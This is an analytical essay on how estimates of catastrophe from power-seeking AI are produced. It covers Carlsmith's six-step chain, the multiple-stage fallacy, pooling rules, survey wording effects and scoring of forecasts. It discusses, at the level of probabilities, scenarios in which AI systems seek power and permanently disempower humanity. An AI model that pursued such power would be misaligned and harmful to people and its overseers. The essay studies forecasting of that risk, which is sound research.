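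| | Built by 2070 | Incentives | Safe ones harder | $1 trillion damage | Permanent loss of power | Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
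| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

The rows show much more clearly than the totals where the estimates differ. Thorstad thought APS systems more likely to be feasible by 2070 than Carlsmith did. Nearly all of the gap between their totals comes from their disagreement over whether safe systems would be so much harder to build and whether humanity could lose power permanently. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to each of the first three steps and much lower probabilities to the last three. They thought dangerous systems were likely to exist but that people would contain them.

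The stated total does not always equal the product of the step probabilities. Kokotajlo, one of several reviewers who distrusted the six-step form, gave credences that multiply to 44% but a total of 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but their median total was 1%. A group's medians need not multiply to its median total, because the median at each step may come from a different person.

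### Too many steps or too few

The distrust goes back to an argument by Yudkowsky, who named the problem the multiple-stage fallacy. His example, from the Alignment Forum article *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, is a forecast from August 2015. The statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and put his overall chance at no more than 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's method implied at most a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets put it at 75%.

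Yudkowsky argues that the mistake was to expect that Trump would still have only even odds at the fifth stage after winning the first four, because winning them would probably mean he was a much stronger candidate than he had seemed. A low forecast in August wasn't necessarily a mistake.

Suppose, for illustration, that a candidate has a 20% chance of being strong and an 80% chance of being weak. Strong candidates pass each of six stages with 90% probability, and weak ones with 40%. The chance of passing the first stage is then 50%, and multiplying that figure across all six stages gives 1.6%. But a candidate who has passed four stages has an 87% chance of being strong, and so an 83% chance of passing the fifth. Accounting for this, the chance of passing all six is 11%, about seven times the naive product.

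AI forecasts could go wrong in the same way. In a world where APS systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, people have presumably ignored or mishandled earlier warnings. A forecaster who fully imagines that world might expect people to mishandle the next stage too, and it is hard to know whether a credence written down in advance reflects this.

Yudkowsky also objected that there may be several ways to reach an outcome, so not every listed step is necessary. His other objection was that people avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can shrink an estimate by adding steps. If each of seven steps should get 98%, the whole chain should get 87%, but a cautious person who gives each step 90% ends up with 48%. This gives a motivated sceptic a reason to keep listing steps. He advised giving up the method altogether.

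The programmer Jeff Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), after Yudkowsky had used his estimate of the odds of reviving frozen bodies as a bad example. Kaufman had made each probability conditional on the earlier ones. He agreed that it is hard to imagine several surprises and update on them fully, and he admitted that the many "other" categories in his first version had added up to a 75% chance of failure. But he thought that listing the steps makes people consider things they would otherwise skip. He pointed out that businesses routinely estimate how many customers will get through a series of steps to a purchase, and that they do much better this way than by guessing the overall rate.

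The sales example is better evidence for the arithmetic than for applying it to AI. A business can count how many people drop out at each step and correct its estimates the next month, but Carlsmith had nothing to count for any of his six steps. The multiplication rule is sound, but it is unclear whether people can estimate the right conditional probabilities without data to check their estimates.

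Estimating the probability of catastrophe without breaking it into steps also introduces bias. A detailed story feels more plausible than a bare claim, even though added detail can never make it more probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in the early 1980s with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and another estimated the chance of both such a break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, though its scenario was a special case of the first. Someone who hears a vivid account of an AI takeover and immediately estimates its probability may make the same error. Carlsmith also warns that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things must happen for its conclusion to be true.

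Adding up routes can inflate an estimate just as multiplying steps can deflate it. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a short forum post, gives the example of ten separate routes to disaster, each with a true probability of 1%. A forecaster who gives each one a modest-looking 5% gets a total of 50% instead of 10%. The post adds that people seldom do this sum explicitly. They tend to say that there are many independent routes to disaster and leave the listener to feel that the total must be large.

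The estimate also depends on which outcome is split into steps. Soares and Lifland both objected that Carlsmith had listed what must go wrong, when he could have listed what must go right. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland complained that Carlsmith asked how to avoid catastrophe, not how to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Someone who gives 80% to any step that sounds fairly likely will put the risk at 26% if they list six such steps to disaster. If they list six such steps to lasting safety, they will put safety at 26% and the risk at 74%.

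Carlsmith knew of these objections and reworked his argument in an appendix. One version has three premises, with a 65% chance that APS systems become feasible, a 35% chance that safe ones are much harder to build, and a 20% chance that the unsafe ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale. The product is again about 5%. He also reworded the argument positively, so that each premise describes something that keeps people safe. The six-step version starts with a 35% chance that APS systems won't be feasible by 2070 and a 20% chance that incentives to build them will be weak if they are. Together, the six steps give about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. About half of that comes from APS systems being infeasible or not worth building, and the rest depends on people making them safe, limiting the damage or recovering from it.

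The agreement between versions is weak evidence that the form made no difference. Carlsmith deliberately kept his numbers consistent, and because he was used to thinking in six steps, he doubted that the exercise removed much bias. A better test would give different versions to different people who hadn't seen the original. Good Judgment's survey came closer to this by asking the superforecasters whether the product of their estimates differed from the probability they would otherwise have given.

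The reviews suggest that the form of the estimate matters less than the dispute implies. Kokotajlo's preferred total was about one and a half times the product of his step probabilities. Soares used a shorter chain, with 85% for APS systems being feasible, 95% for the difficulty of making them safe and 95% for catastrophe after that, which gives about 77%. Regrouping Carlsmith's steps could not raise his 5% to that figure. Soares disagreed with Carlsmith about the world, expecting civilisation to respond so incompetently that it would probably fail to solve even a fairly easy safety problem.

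### When the inputs are uncertain

Each credence in a chain is itself a best guess. A forecaster might write 50% for a step while thinking that, with more knowledge, they would say either 10% or 90%. Suppose there are two steps like this. Multiplying the best guesses gives 25%. If the two uncertainties have nothing to do with each other, the four equally likely combinations are:

| | Second step 10% | Second step 90% |
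|---|---|---|
| First step 10% | 1% | 9% |
| First step 90% | 9% | 81% |

The four possible values average 25%, the same as the product of the best guesses. But three of them are 9% or lower, so the actual risk is probably well below 25%, with a one-in-four chance that it is far above.

Suppose that one underlying fact, such as how hard it is to control AI, determines the probability of both steps, so that both are 10% or both are 90%. The total risk is then 1% or 81%, and the average is 41%. Multiplying the best guesses gives the average risk only when the steps' uncertainties are unrelated and each best guess is an average. When the steps' probabilities rise and fall together, the product is too low, which is another form of the error in the Trump forecast.

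*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows how much a spread of values can matter. The paradox is that a galaxy with so many stars seems bound to contain other civilisations, yet nobody has seen one. The usual calculation multiplies several factors, such as the fraction of planets with life, using a single value for each. The paper gives a toy version with nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the best guess of 0.1 for each gives a product of one in a billion. With 100 billion stars, that predicts 100 civilisations and makes an empty galaxy all but impossible. Drawing the nine factors at random from their ranges instead leaves the galaxy empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny and high draws elsewhere can't make up for them.

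An entry to an AI essay contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker, applied the technique to AI. The essayist asked 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts to some degree, to estimate the probability of each step in a chain modelled on Carlsmith's, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence. A simple calculation from their answers gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI. The essayist then built 5,000 synthetic forecasts by picking one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the answers together. Just over half of the forecasts were below 3%, and around 5% of them were at least 50%. The essay's headline figure was the geometric mean of the odds, 1.6%.

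The 1.6% isn't a better estimate of the risk than the simple average of the synthetic forecasts, which stayed near 15%. One would expect a few very low products to produce a low geometric mean, as in Freitas-Groff's reference classes. The average is the relevant number for a person deciding how worried to be about an event that happens once or not at all. Someone who thinks there is a 75% chance that the risk is 1% and a 25% chance that it is 57% should bet as though the risk were 15%.

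The galaxy is different because its 100 billion stars all share the same unknown probability of producing a civilisation. Uncertainty about that probability greatly raises the chance that none of them did, even though the average number of civilisations is still 100. The essay modelled AI catastrophe as a single trial, so uncertainty about its probability has no such effect.

Picking each answer from a different respondent also breaks the link between steps. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave high numbers for almost every step. Random mixing pairs one person's pessimism about building safe systems with another's confidence about containing unsafe ones, a combination that perhaps nobody believes. The essayist acknowledged that the technique fails if the steps are correlated, and found that merging some of them made very low-risk results less common. The essay argues more persuasively that if a middling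 average combines a risk that is probably low with one that is possibly enormous, research that shows which is real could be worth more than refining the average further. The essayist thought the most informative step to study was whether people could contain a system that was already trying to take power.

### When the chain itself is wrong

All of this assumes that the steps describe the problem correctly. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability of a catastrophe X is:

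P(X) = P(X given the model is right) × P(model is right) + P(X given the model is wrong) × P(model is wrong)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader who finds the argument very solid might still allow a one-in-a-thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it does. The chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. If the disaster did happen, the likely explanation would be a flaw in the report rather than extreme bad luck.

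A one-in-a-thousand chance of error is a low estimate for the report. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1 to 1% of papers if all papers faced the same scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The error can be in the background theory, the model built from it or the calculation. Even simple calculations go wrong. Studies of hospital drug charts imply dose errors in 1 to 2% of cases, although the staff had strong reasons to be careful.

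The correction matters most for extreme estimates. Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% holds only if he is almost certain that his reasoning is sound. A 1% chance that it isn't, with a 1% risk of catastrophe in that case, would raise his total to about 0.01%, or 500 times as much. Ord and his co-authors note that an extremely high estimate would fall for the same reason, but that a small chance of error barely changes a moderately high one.

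With AI, however, the chance of error is not small. Carlsmith suspected that detailed visions of the future like his are generally wrong, and he worried that most of the people he discussed AI risk with were already concerned about it. Suppose a reader gives his chain a 70% chance of being the right way to think about the problem. If the risk is 2% when the chain is wrong, the overall estimate is 4.1%. If that risk is 20%, the estimate is 9.5%. The formula doesn't determine which figure to use, because the risk under a wrong model is another prior that is hard to find.

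One forum writer's estimates show how much can depend on this final adjustment. The chain came from the podcaster Liron Shapira, who lists 11 claims, such as "AGI isn't coming soon", any one of which would be a reason not to expect AI to kill everyone. The writer gave each claim a probability and calculated a risk of 37.5%. They thought this was far too high and discounted it, because earlier predictions of the end of the world had failed, superforecasters were much less worried, and AI developers and officials, who presumably knew more, seemed calm. The published figure was 3.38%.

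In 2026 the same writer went through the list again and got 42.2%. They dropped two of the discounts because they now thought it wrong to compare scientists' warnings with religious prophecies and because the heads of AI companies were no longer calm. They kept the discount for superforecasters, using the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median of 0.88% by 2050, but cut its weight from 80% to 60%. The new total was 0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.2%, or about 17.4%.

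This has the same form as the wrong-model formula, with a 40% chance that the chain is right and a 0.88% risk if it isn't. If the writer had shrunk the new odds by the same overall factor as the year before, the result would have been about 4%. So nearly all of the rise from 3.38% to 17.4% came from the change in discounts rather than from a year of news about AI. The writer called the 60% weight on the chain being wrong largely arbitrary. At 80% the total would have been 9%, and at 40% it would have been 26%.

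## How question wording and pooling change the answer

Each credence in a chain of steps, like each overall total, is a person's answer to a question. When a survey asks many people that question, the published number also depends on how the organisers word it and how they combine the answers.

### Percentages and odds

Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked several hundred college graduates from the general public the same questions about extinction. It recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the results in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

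The first version of the questions asked for a percentage. The median answers were 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, which put the public between the superforecasters and the experts. The institute then gave the same people eight or ten examples of rare events and their probabilities, such as the roughly 1 in 300,000 chance that lightning kills a given person, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

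Karger thinks people rarely deal with probabilities as small as one in a million, so they may write 2% when they mean something closer to 1 in 300,000. He recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about human extinction from AI. When the interviewer asked whether she put the chance at zero, she said it was maybe 15%.

The experiment doesn't show that the lower answers are better. It changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it can't separate their effects. The examples may also have acted as an anchor. In a follow-up, the institute removed the rarest events from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest probability left. Karger says they may have been badly calibrated, or they may only have meant that the risk is very low. In the second case, the figure of 1 in 15 million depends partly on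 which examples the institute included. The figure is also hard to believe as a forecast, because Ord's *The Precipice* puts the risk of existential catastrophe from asteroids and comets alone at about one in a million over the next century, which is about 15 times higher.

Examples can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that a bee or wasp sting kills a given American, and she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the true figure is about 1 in 50,000. This is a single case, but researchers could find out which way of asking works best by testing different ways on rare events with known rates. Karger said in 2024 that an early experiment of this kind, with a few hundred people, had found that some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others.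 The institute had not yet repeated the 1-in-X experiment with experts or superforecasters.

### Tasks and occupations

The largest body of evidence on how AI researchers respond to wording comes from AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project. It has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI venues, and it gives different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. Because the groups are random, a large difference between their answers probably comes from the wording.

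*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated the same for every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The table gives the year by which each pooled forecast reaches 50%.

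| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey. Researchers answered the survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

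Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap between the tasks and occupations versions. Only the tasks version told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupations version first asked about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then asked respondents to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about difficult cases may have led respondents to give later dates. Some may also have pictured employers actually replacing their workers, although the question asked only what would be feasible.

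Answers also change when the same question is asked in a different form. Half the respondents gave the probability that machines could do every task within 10, 20 or 40 years. The other half gave the number of years until that probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. In 2023 the first group's answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance after 17. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so the survey gives them equal weight.

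These gaps affect estimates of catastrophe because many of them are chains of steps that begin with whether something will happen by a given date. Carlsmith's first step was whether dangerous systems would be feasible by 2070. His definition of those systems was less demanding than "every task", but a forecaster using the survey for that step would find that 2070 is well after the 50% date for tasks and well before the 50% date for occupations.

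### The extinction question

The survey also includes a question about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each researcher sees one of three versions of this question.

| What the question asks about | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
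| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is one of several ways AI could cause the outcome, so the second probability shouldn't be higher than the first, but it was in both years. The 2023 gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. No individual contradicted themselves, because nobody saw both versions. The likely cause is that naming a mechanism makes an outcome easier to imagine, as Tversky and Kahneman found with their question about the invasion of Poland. The 100-year limit made little difference, either because researchers expect most of the danger within a century or because they paid little attention to the deadline.

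Nearly every respondent also answered a broader question, which told them to assume that machines able to do every task will exist and to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the worst outcome was 9%, although the assumption and the broader description should both have made it higher than 16.2%. Having to consider four other outcomes when dividing the 100% may have lowered it.

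AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports a median answer of 5% and mentions another survey of researchers in which the median answer to a similar but not identical question was 2%.

Portfolio reports that the median for the first version of the extinction question rose from 5% to 10% in the 2024 survey, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The doubling makes the change look larger than it is because people tend to answer in round numbers. The median stays at 5% until half of them give a higher figure, and then it can jump to 10%. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the version. In 2024, the share across all three versions was 51%.

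Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 1-in-X experiment doesn't undermine these results. Someone who privately thinks the risk is one in a million but feels they must answer in whole percentages would write 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would write 5%. Many researchers gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if those answers also stood for tiny risks. She adds that only one study has found the effect, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give slightly higher estimates than the rest.

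Her first point is weaker than it seems, because the public did what she finds hard to imagine, giving a median of 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in the other. AI researchers' greater training with numbers may protect them from this, but nobody has tested it. The agreement between the survey's own versions doesn't settle this either, since they all ask for percentages. The point about researchers who have thought more about the subject is better evidence, though Grace and colleagues warn that people may think a lot about a danger because they already fear it.

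### People who don't answer

AI Impacts sent the 2024 survey to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. The response rate in 2023 was 15%. If the researchers who didn't respond would have answered differently, the results have non-response bias, and a larger sample wouldn't remove it.

The organisers tried to limit this bias. In 2023 they wrote to every author they could reach, described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", offered $50 and sent several reminders. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last page, so few sceptics can have quit over the extinction question. Researchers who work on AI safety probably respond more often, but only 10.3% of respondents said they had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The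 median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5% among respondents who had given that subject little or no thought, and they are unlikely to have taken the survey because they were worried about AI.

Two other differences in response rates partly offset each other. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate and gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for Europeans and North Americans, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the estimate.

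This evidence makes it unlikely that worried researchers produced the 5% by responding in large numbers. It is less informative about sceptics who never opened the survey. In 2024 AI Impacts offered non-respondents a link to explain their reasons, and only 12 people used it. Two said they wanted to prevent the effects they expected such research to have.

The 2024 median of 10% is also easier to overturn than the 5% was. Suppose that 51% of those who replied put the risk at 10% or more, but only 40% of the nine-tenths who didn't reply would have. Then about 41% of all the researchers would put the risk at 10% or more, and the median would fall below 10%. For the true median to be below 1%, however, more than half of those who didn't reply would have to put the risk below 1%, far from the median their colleagues reported.

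Who is invited to a survey can affect its results as much as who replies. Portfolio reports that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts collects names. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, points out that surveying AI researchers at all introduces a bias, since people who enter a field may be unusually optimistic about its potential.

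*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows the effect of letting people select themselves. Before the event, the audience at Harvard gave a mean risk estimate of 50.5%, and the median answer was in the range from 40% to 60%. The question came from the AI Impacts survey, in which researchers had given a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. Some of the difference may come from the two years of AI progress between the surveys and from changes to the question, which added the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges to choose from. But people who choose to spend an evening hearing about AI risk are unlikely to be representative of any wider group.

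### Combining the answers

Organisers usually want to combine the answers they collect into one number. Suppose five forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 3%, 12% and 50%. The mean is 13.1%, the median is 3%, and the geometric mean of the odds, which Freitas-Groff used to get his lower average, is 2.8%.

Each pooling rule depends on a different assumption about why the forecasters disagree. Taking the mean assumes that their forecasts are rival theories, each with a one-in-five chance of being right. Under that assumption, 13.1% is the total probability of catastrophe. Ten of those 13.1 percentage points come from the forecaster who said 50%.

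The median is the middle forecast, so a wild number counts no more than a moderate one on the same side. This makes it useful when some answers may be careless or mischievous, but it also ignores how far above the median the more worried people's forecasts are.

The geometric mean of odds treats the forecasts as noisy readings of the same evidence, where each error multiplies the odds. A forecast with odds ten times too high then cancels out one with odds ten times too low. The table shows how each rule's result changes when one forecast becomes more extreme.

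| Rule | Original five forecasts | 0.1% becomes one in a billion | 50% becomes 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.1% | 13.1% | 22.9% |
| Median | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.8% | 0.18% | 6.8% |

The arithmetic mean barely responds to extreme confidence that there is no danger, whereas the geometric mean responds strongly to extreme confidence in either direction. A single forecast of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero, regardless of the other forecasts.

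The rules also differ in how they take in new evidence. Suppose all five forecasters see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of catastrophe. Each multiplies their odds by 10, so the geometric mean of odds also rises tenfold, which gives a probability of 22.6% whether they update before or after pooling. The order matters for the arithmetic mean. Pooling the updated forecasts gives 36%, while updating the original mean gives 60%. If the forecasters are treated as rival theories, 60% is correct, because the evidence was more probable according to those who expected catastrophe, and each of them should now get more than a fifth of the weight.

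The geometric mean of odds has done well on questions that have since resolved when the result is pushed away from 50%. In 2014 the statistician Ville Satopää and his colleagues tested a rule that does this by raising the geometric mean of the odds to a power greater than 1. On forecasts by over 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical events, it beat several widely used alternatives. The rule makes this adjustment because each forecaster may hold only part of the evidence, so if many of them independently lean the same way, the group should be more confident than any one member.

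That record doesn't transfer easily to AI catastrophe. Geopolitical questions resolve within months, and the forecasters may know different things about them, whereas people who estimate extinction risk have mostly read the same arguments. With a power of 1.5, the adjustment cuts the 2.8% in the example to 0.5%, which could be a serious error if the forecasters disagree because some of them have a wrong picture of the world. In that case the mean fits the problem better, though it depends heavily on how many alarmed people the organisers happened to recruit.

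Pooling also affects forecasts of dates. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each researcher's answers, giving the probability of full automation over time, and then averaged the curves. In a reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* gives answers about tasks and occupations equal weight and recommends reporting a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. These figures still leave out much of the disagreement, because the middle half of the experts put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

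### The spread in the 2022 tournament

The choice of pooling rule matters most when people in the same group disagree widely, as they did in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3%, with the middle half of answers between 0.25% and 12%. Given those quartiles, the mean must be between 3.8% and about 29%, which is higher than the median. Some experts gave answers close to 100%. Because there were only 29 AI experts, a single forecast of 99% adds 3.4 percentage points to the mean, more than the median itself.

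The 88 superforecasters' estimates were spread even more widely in relative terms, with the highest about 100 billion times the lowest. Some tournament participants answered exactly zero, so taking a geometric mean would require either dropping them or replacing their zeros with a small number. Both choices affect the result. Dropping them removes the most confident sceptics, and replacing zero with one in a quadrillion lowers the mean much more than replacing it with one in a million.

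The institute avoids that problem by using medians, which also keep a few extreme answers from dominating. But the median is far from the views of both the least worried quarter of the experts and the most worried quarter.

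## Whether the forecasts can be checked

Readers can't judge an estimate's accuracy from the number alone, whether it is one person's or pooled from several. Forecasters usually earn trust by making many predictions that others can later check against events. This is hard for AI catastrophe because it hasn't happened and most of the forecasts' deadlines are decades away.

### Scoring a probability

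A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability once people know the outcome. The best known is the Brier score, in which the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a defence of forecasting by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, gives an example. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023, and on 11 February 2022 their forecast reached 70%. Russia invaded on 24 February, so the earlier forecast scores (0.34 − 1)², or 0.44, and the later one scores 0.09.

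The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Written as a penalty, it is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. The penalties are 1.08 for the December forecast and 0.36 for the February one.

Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe. Suppose an event has probability p and the forecaster says q. The average Brier score is then p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is the penalty for saying anything other than p.

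The rules are much less useful for rare events. The table compares a forecast of 1% with one of 0.001%.

| Forecast | Brier score if nothing happens | Brier score if the event happens | Log penalty if nothing happens | Log penalty if the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.001% | 0.0000000001 | 0.99998 | 0.00001 | 11.5 |

If one forecast puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.001%, and no catastrophe happens, their Brier scores differ by only 0.0001. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), the pooled forecasts of superforecasters scored 0.146 in tournaments and those of regular forecasters scored 0.195. That gap is hundreds of times as large, so a forecaster who does well on everyday questions can easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand about a rare event and still have a good overall score.

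### Can anyone detect an overestimate?

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records are useless for judging forecasts of AI catastrophe. For example, a forecaster who puts the risk at 1% may have a better record than one who puts it at one in a million. The first forecaster may be only slightly better on ordinary questions and still overestimate rare events by a factor of thousands.

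They support this with a thought experiment about two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other, more cautious, does the same but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the forecasters differ on only 1% of questions. On those questions, the cautious forecaster's log penalty is worse by roughly 0.01 on average and its Brier score by roughly 0.0001. Over all questions, the average gaps are about 0.0001 and 0.000001.

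Luck also affects the scores. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the average over N questions has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). This standard deviation must be much smaller than the gap between two forecasters' expected scores before anyone can be confident which forecaster is better. That requires about a hundred million forecasts with the log score and about a trillion with the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a systematic overestimate of rare events is "simply empirically undetectable".

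The conclusion is too strong, because the thought experiment assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so much of the luck comes from who gets the harder ones. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ on only one in 100, and about 100,000 questions are enough to tell them apart. Around 1,000 of those questions have a true probability below 1%, averaging 0.5%. The cautious forecaster's answers imply that ten of these events will happen, but only about five do.

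Nobody answers 100,000 questions, but an organiser could ask only the 1,000 about rare events. Larger errors would show up with fewer questions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if 1% were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of none happening.

Such a test would reveal a habit of overestimating, say, dam failures and plane crashes. It would not show whether the same person overestimates AI catastrophe, and on this point a different objection from Narayanan and Kapoor is more convincing. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, the record would be no reason to believe it. Forecasting skill carries over only to similar questions, and nobody has a record on questions similar to AI extinction.

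### Does scoring reward high forecasts?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the log score encourages forecasters to overestimate. Someone who gives an event a probability of zero gets an infinite penalty if it happens, which no success on other forecasts can offset. They infer that a forecaster with only a rough range in mind should rationally report the higher end.

They are more accurate in a footnote, where they say that the best report is the mean of the range, which may be well above the median. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 25% chance that it is 3.7%. The mean is 1%, and reporting 1% gives the best expected log score. Reporting either 3.7% or the median of 0.1% worsens the expected score by about 0.014. The expected Brier score is also best at 1%. The mean is the right figure for a single event, as it was with the chains of uncertain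 steps, so reporting it doesn't distort the forecast.

The log score doesn't generally penalize low forecasts more than high ones. If the true risk is 1%, a forecast of 10% has an expected penalty about 0.071 higher than a forecast of 1%, while a forecast of 0.001% has one about 0.059 higher. The expected penalty for a low forecast becomes very large only when the forecast is extremely close to zero.

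Scoring gives forecasters an incentive to set the probability of extinction too low. If humanity died out, nobody would be left to score the forecasts, so they can only be scored if humanity survives, and then the best forecast is 0%. In practice, forecasters may not care about scores they won't receive for decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. If published estimates of AI risk are too high, the reason is more likely to be who makes them than how they are scored.

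### The 2022 tournament three years on

The most direct check so far comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises how the 169 participants did.

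Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Both groups expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. Three of the questions were about benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. The fourth asked when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. That happened in July 2025.

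| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Although the two groups were equally accurate overall, the experts were less wrong about AI and more wrong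 about climate because they expected faster progress in both fields.

The experts gave each of the four AI outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, these likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65. But all four reflect the rapid improvement of language models, so the combined evidence probably favours the experts by little more than a single ratio of 3 or 4. It is a reason to trust them somewhat more about the speed of AI progress. Their median for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', but that estimate also depends on whether people can control a very capable system, which none of these questions tested.

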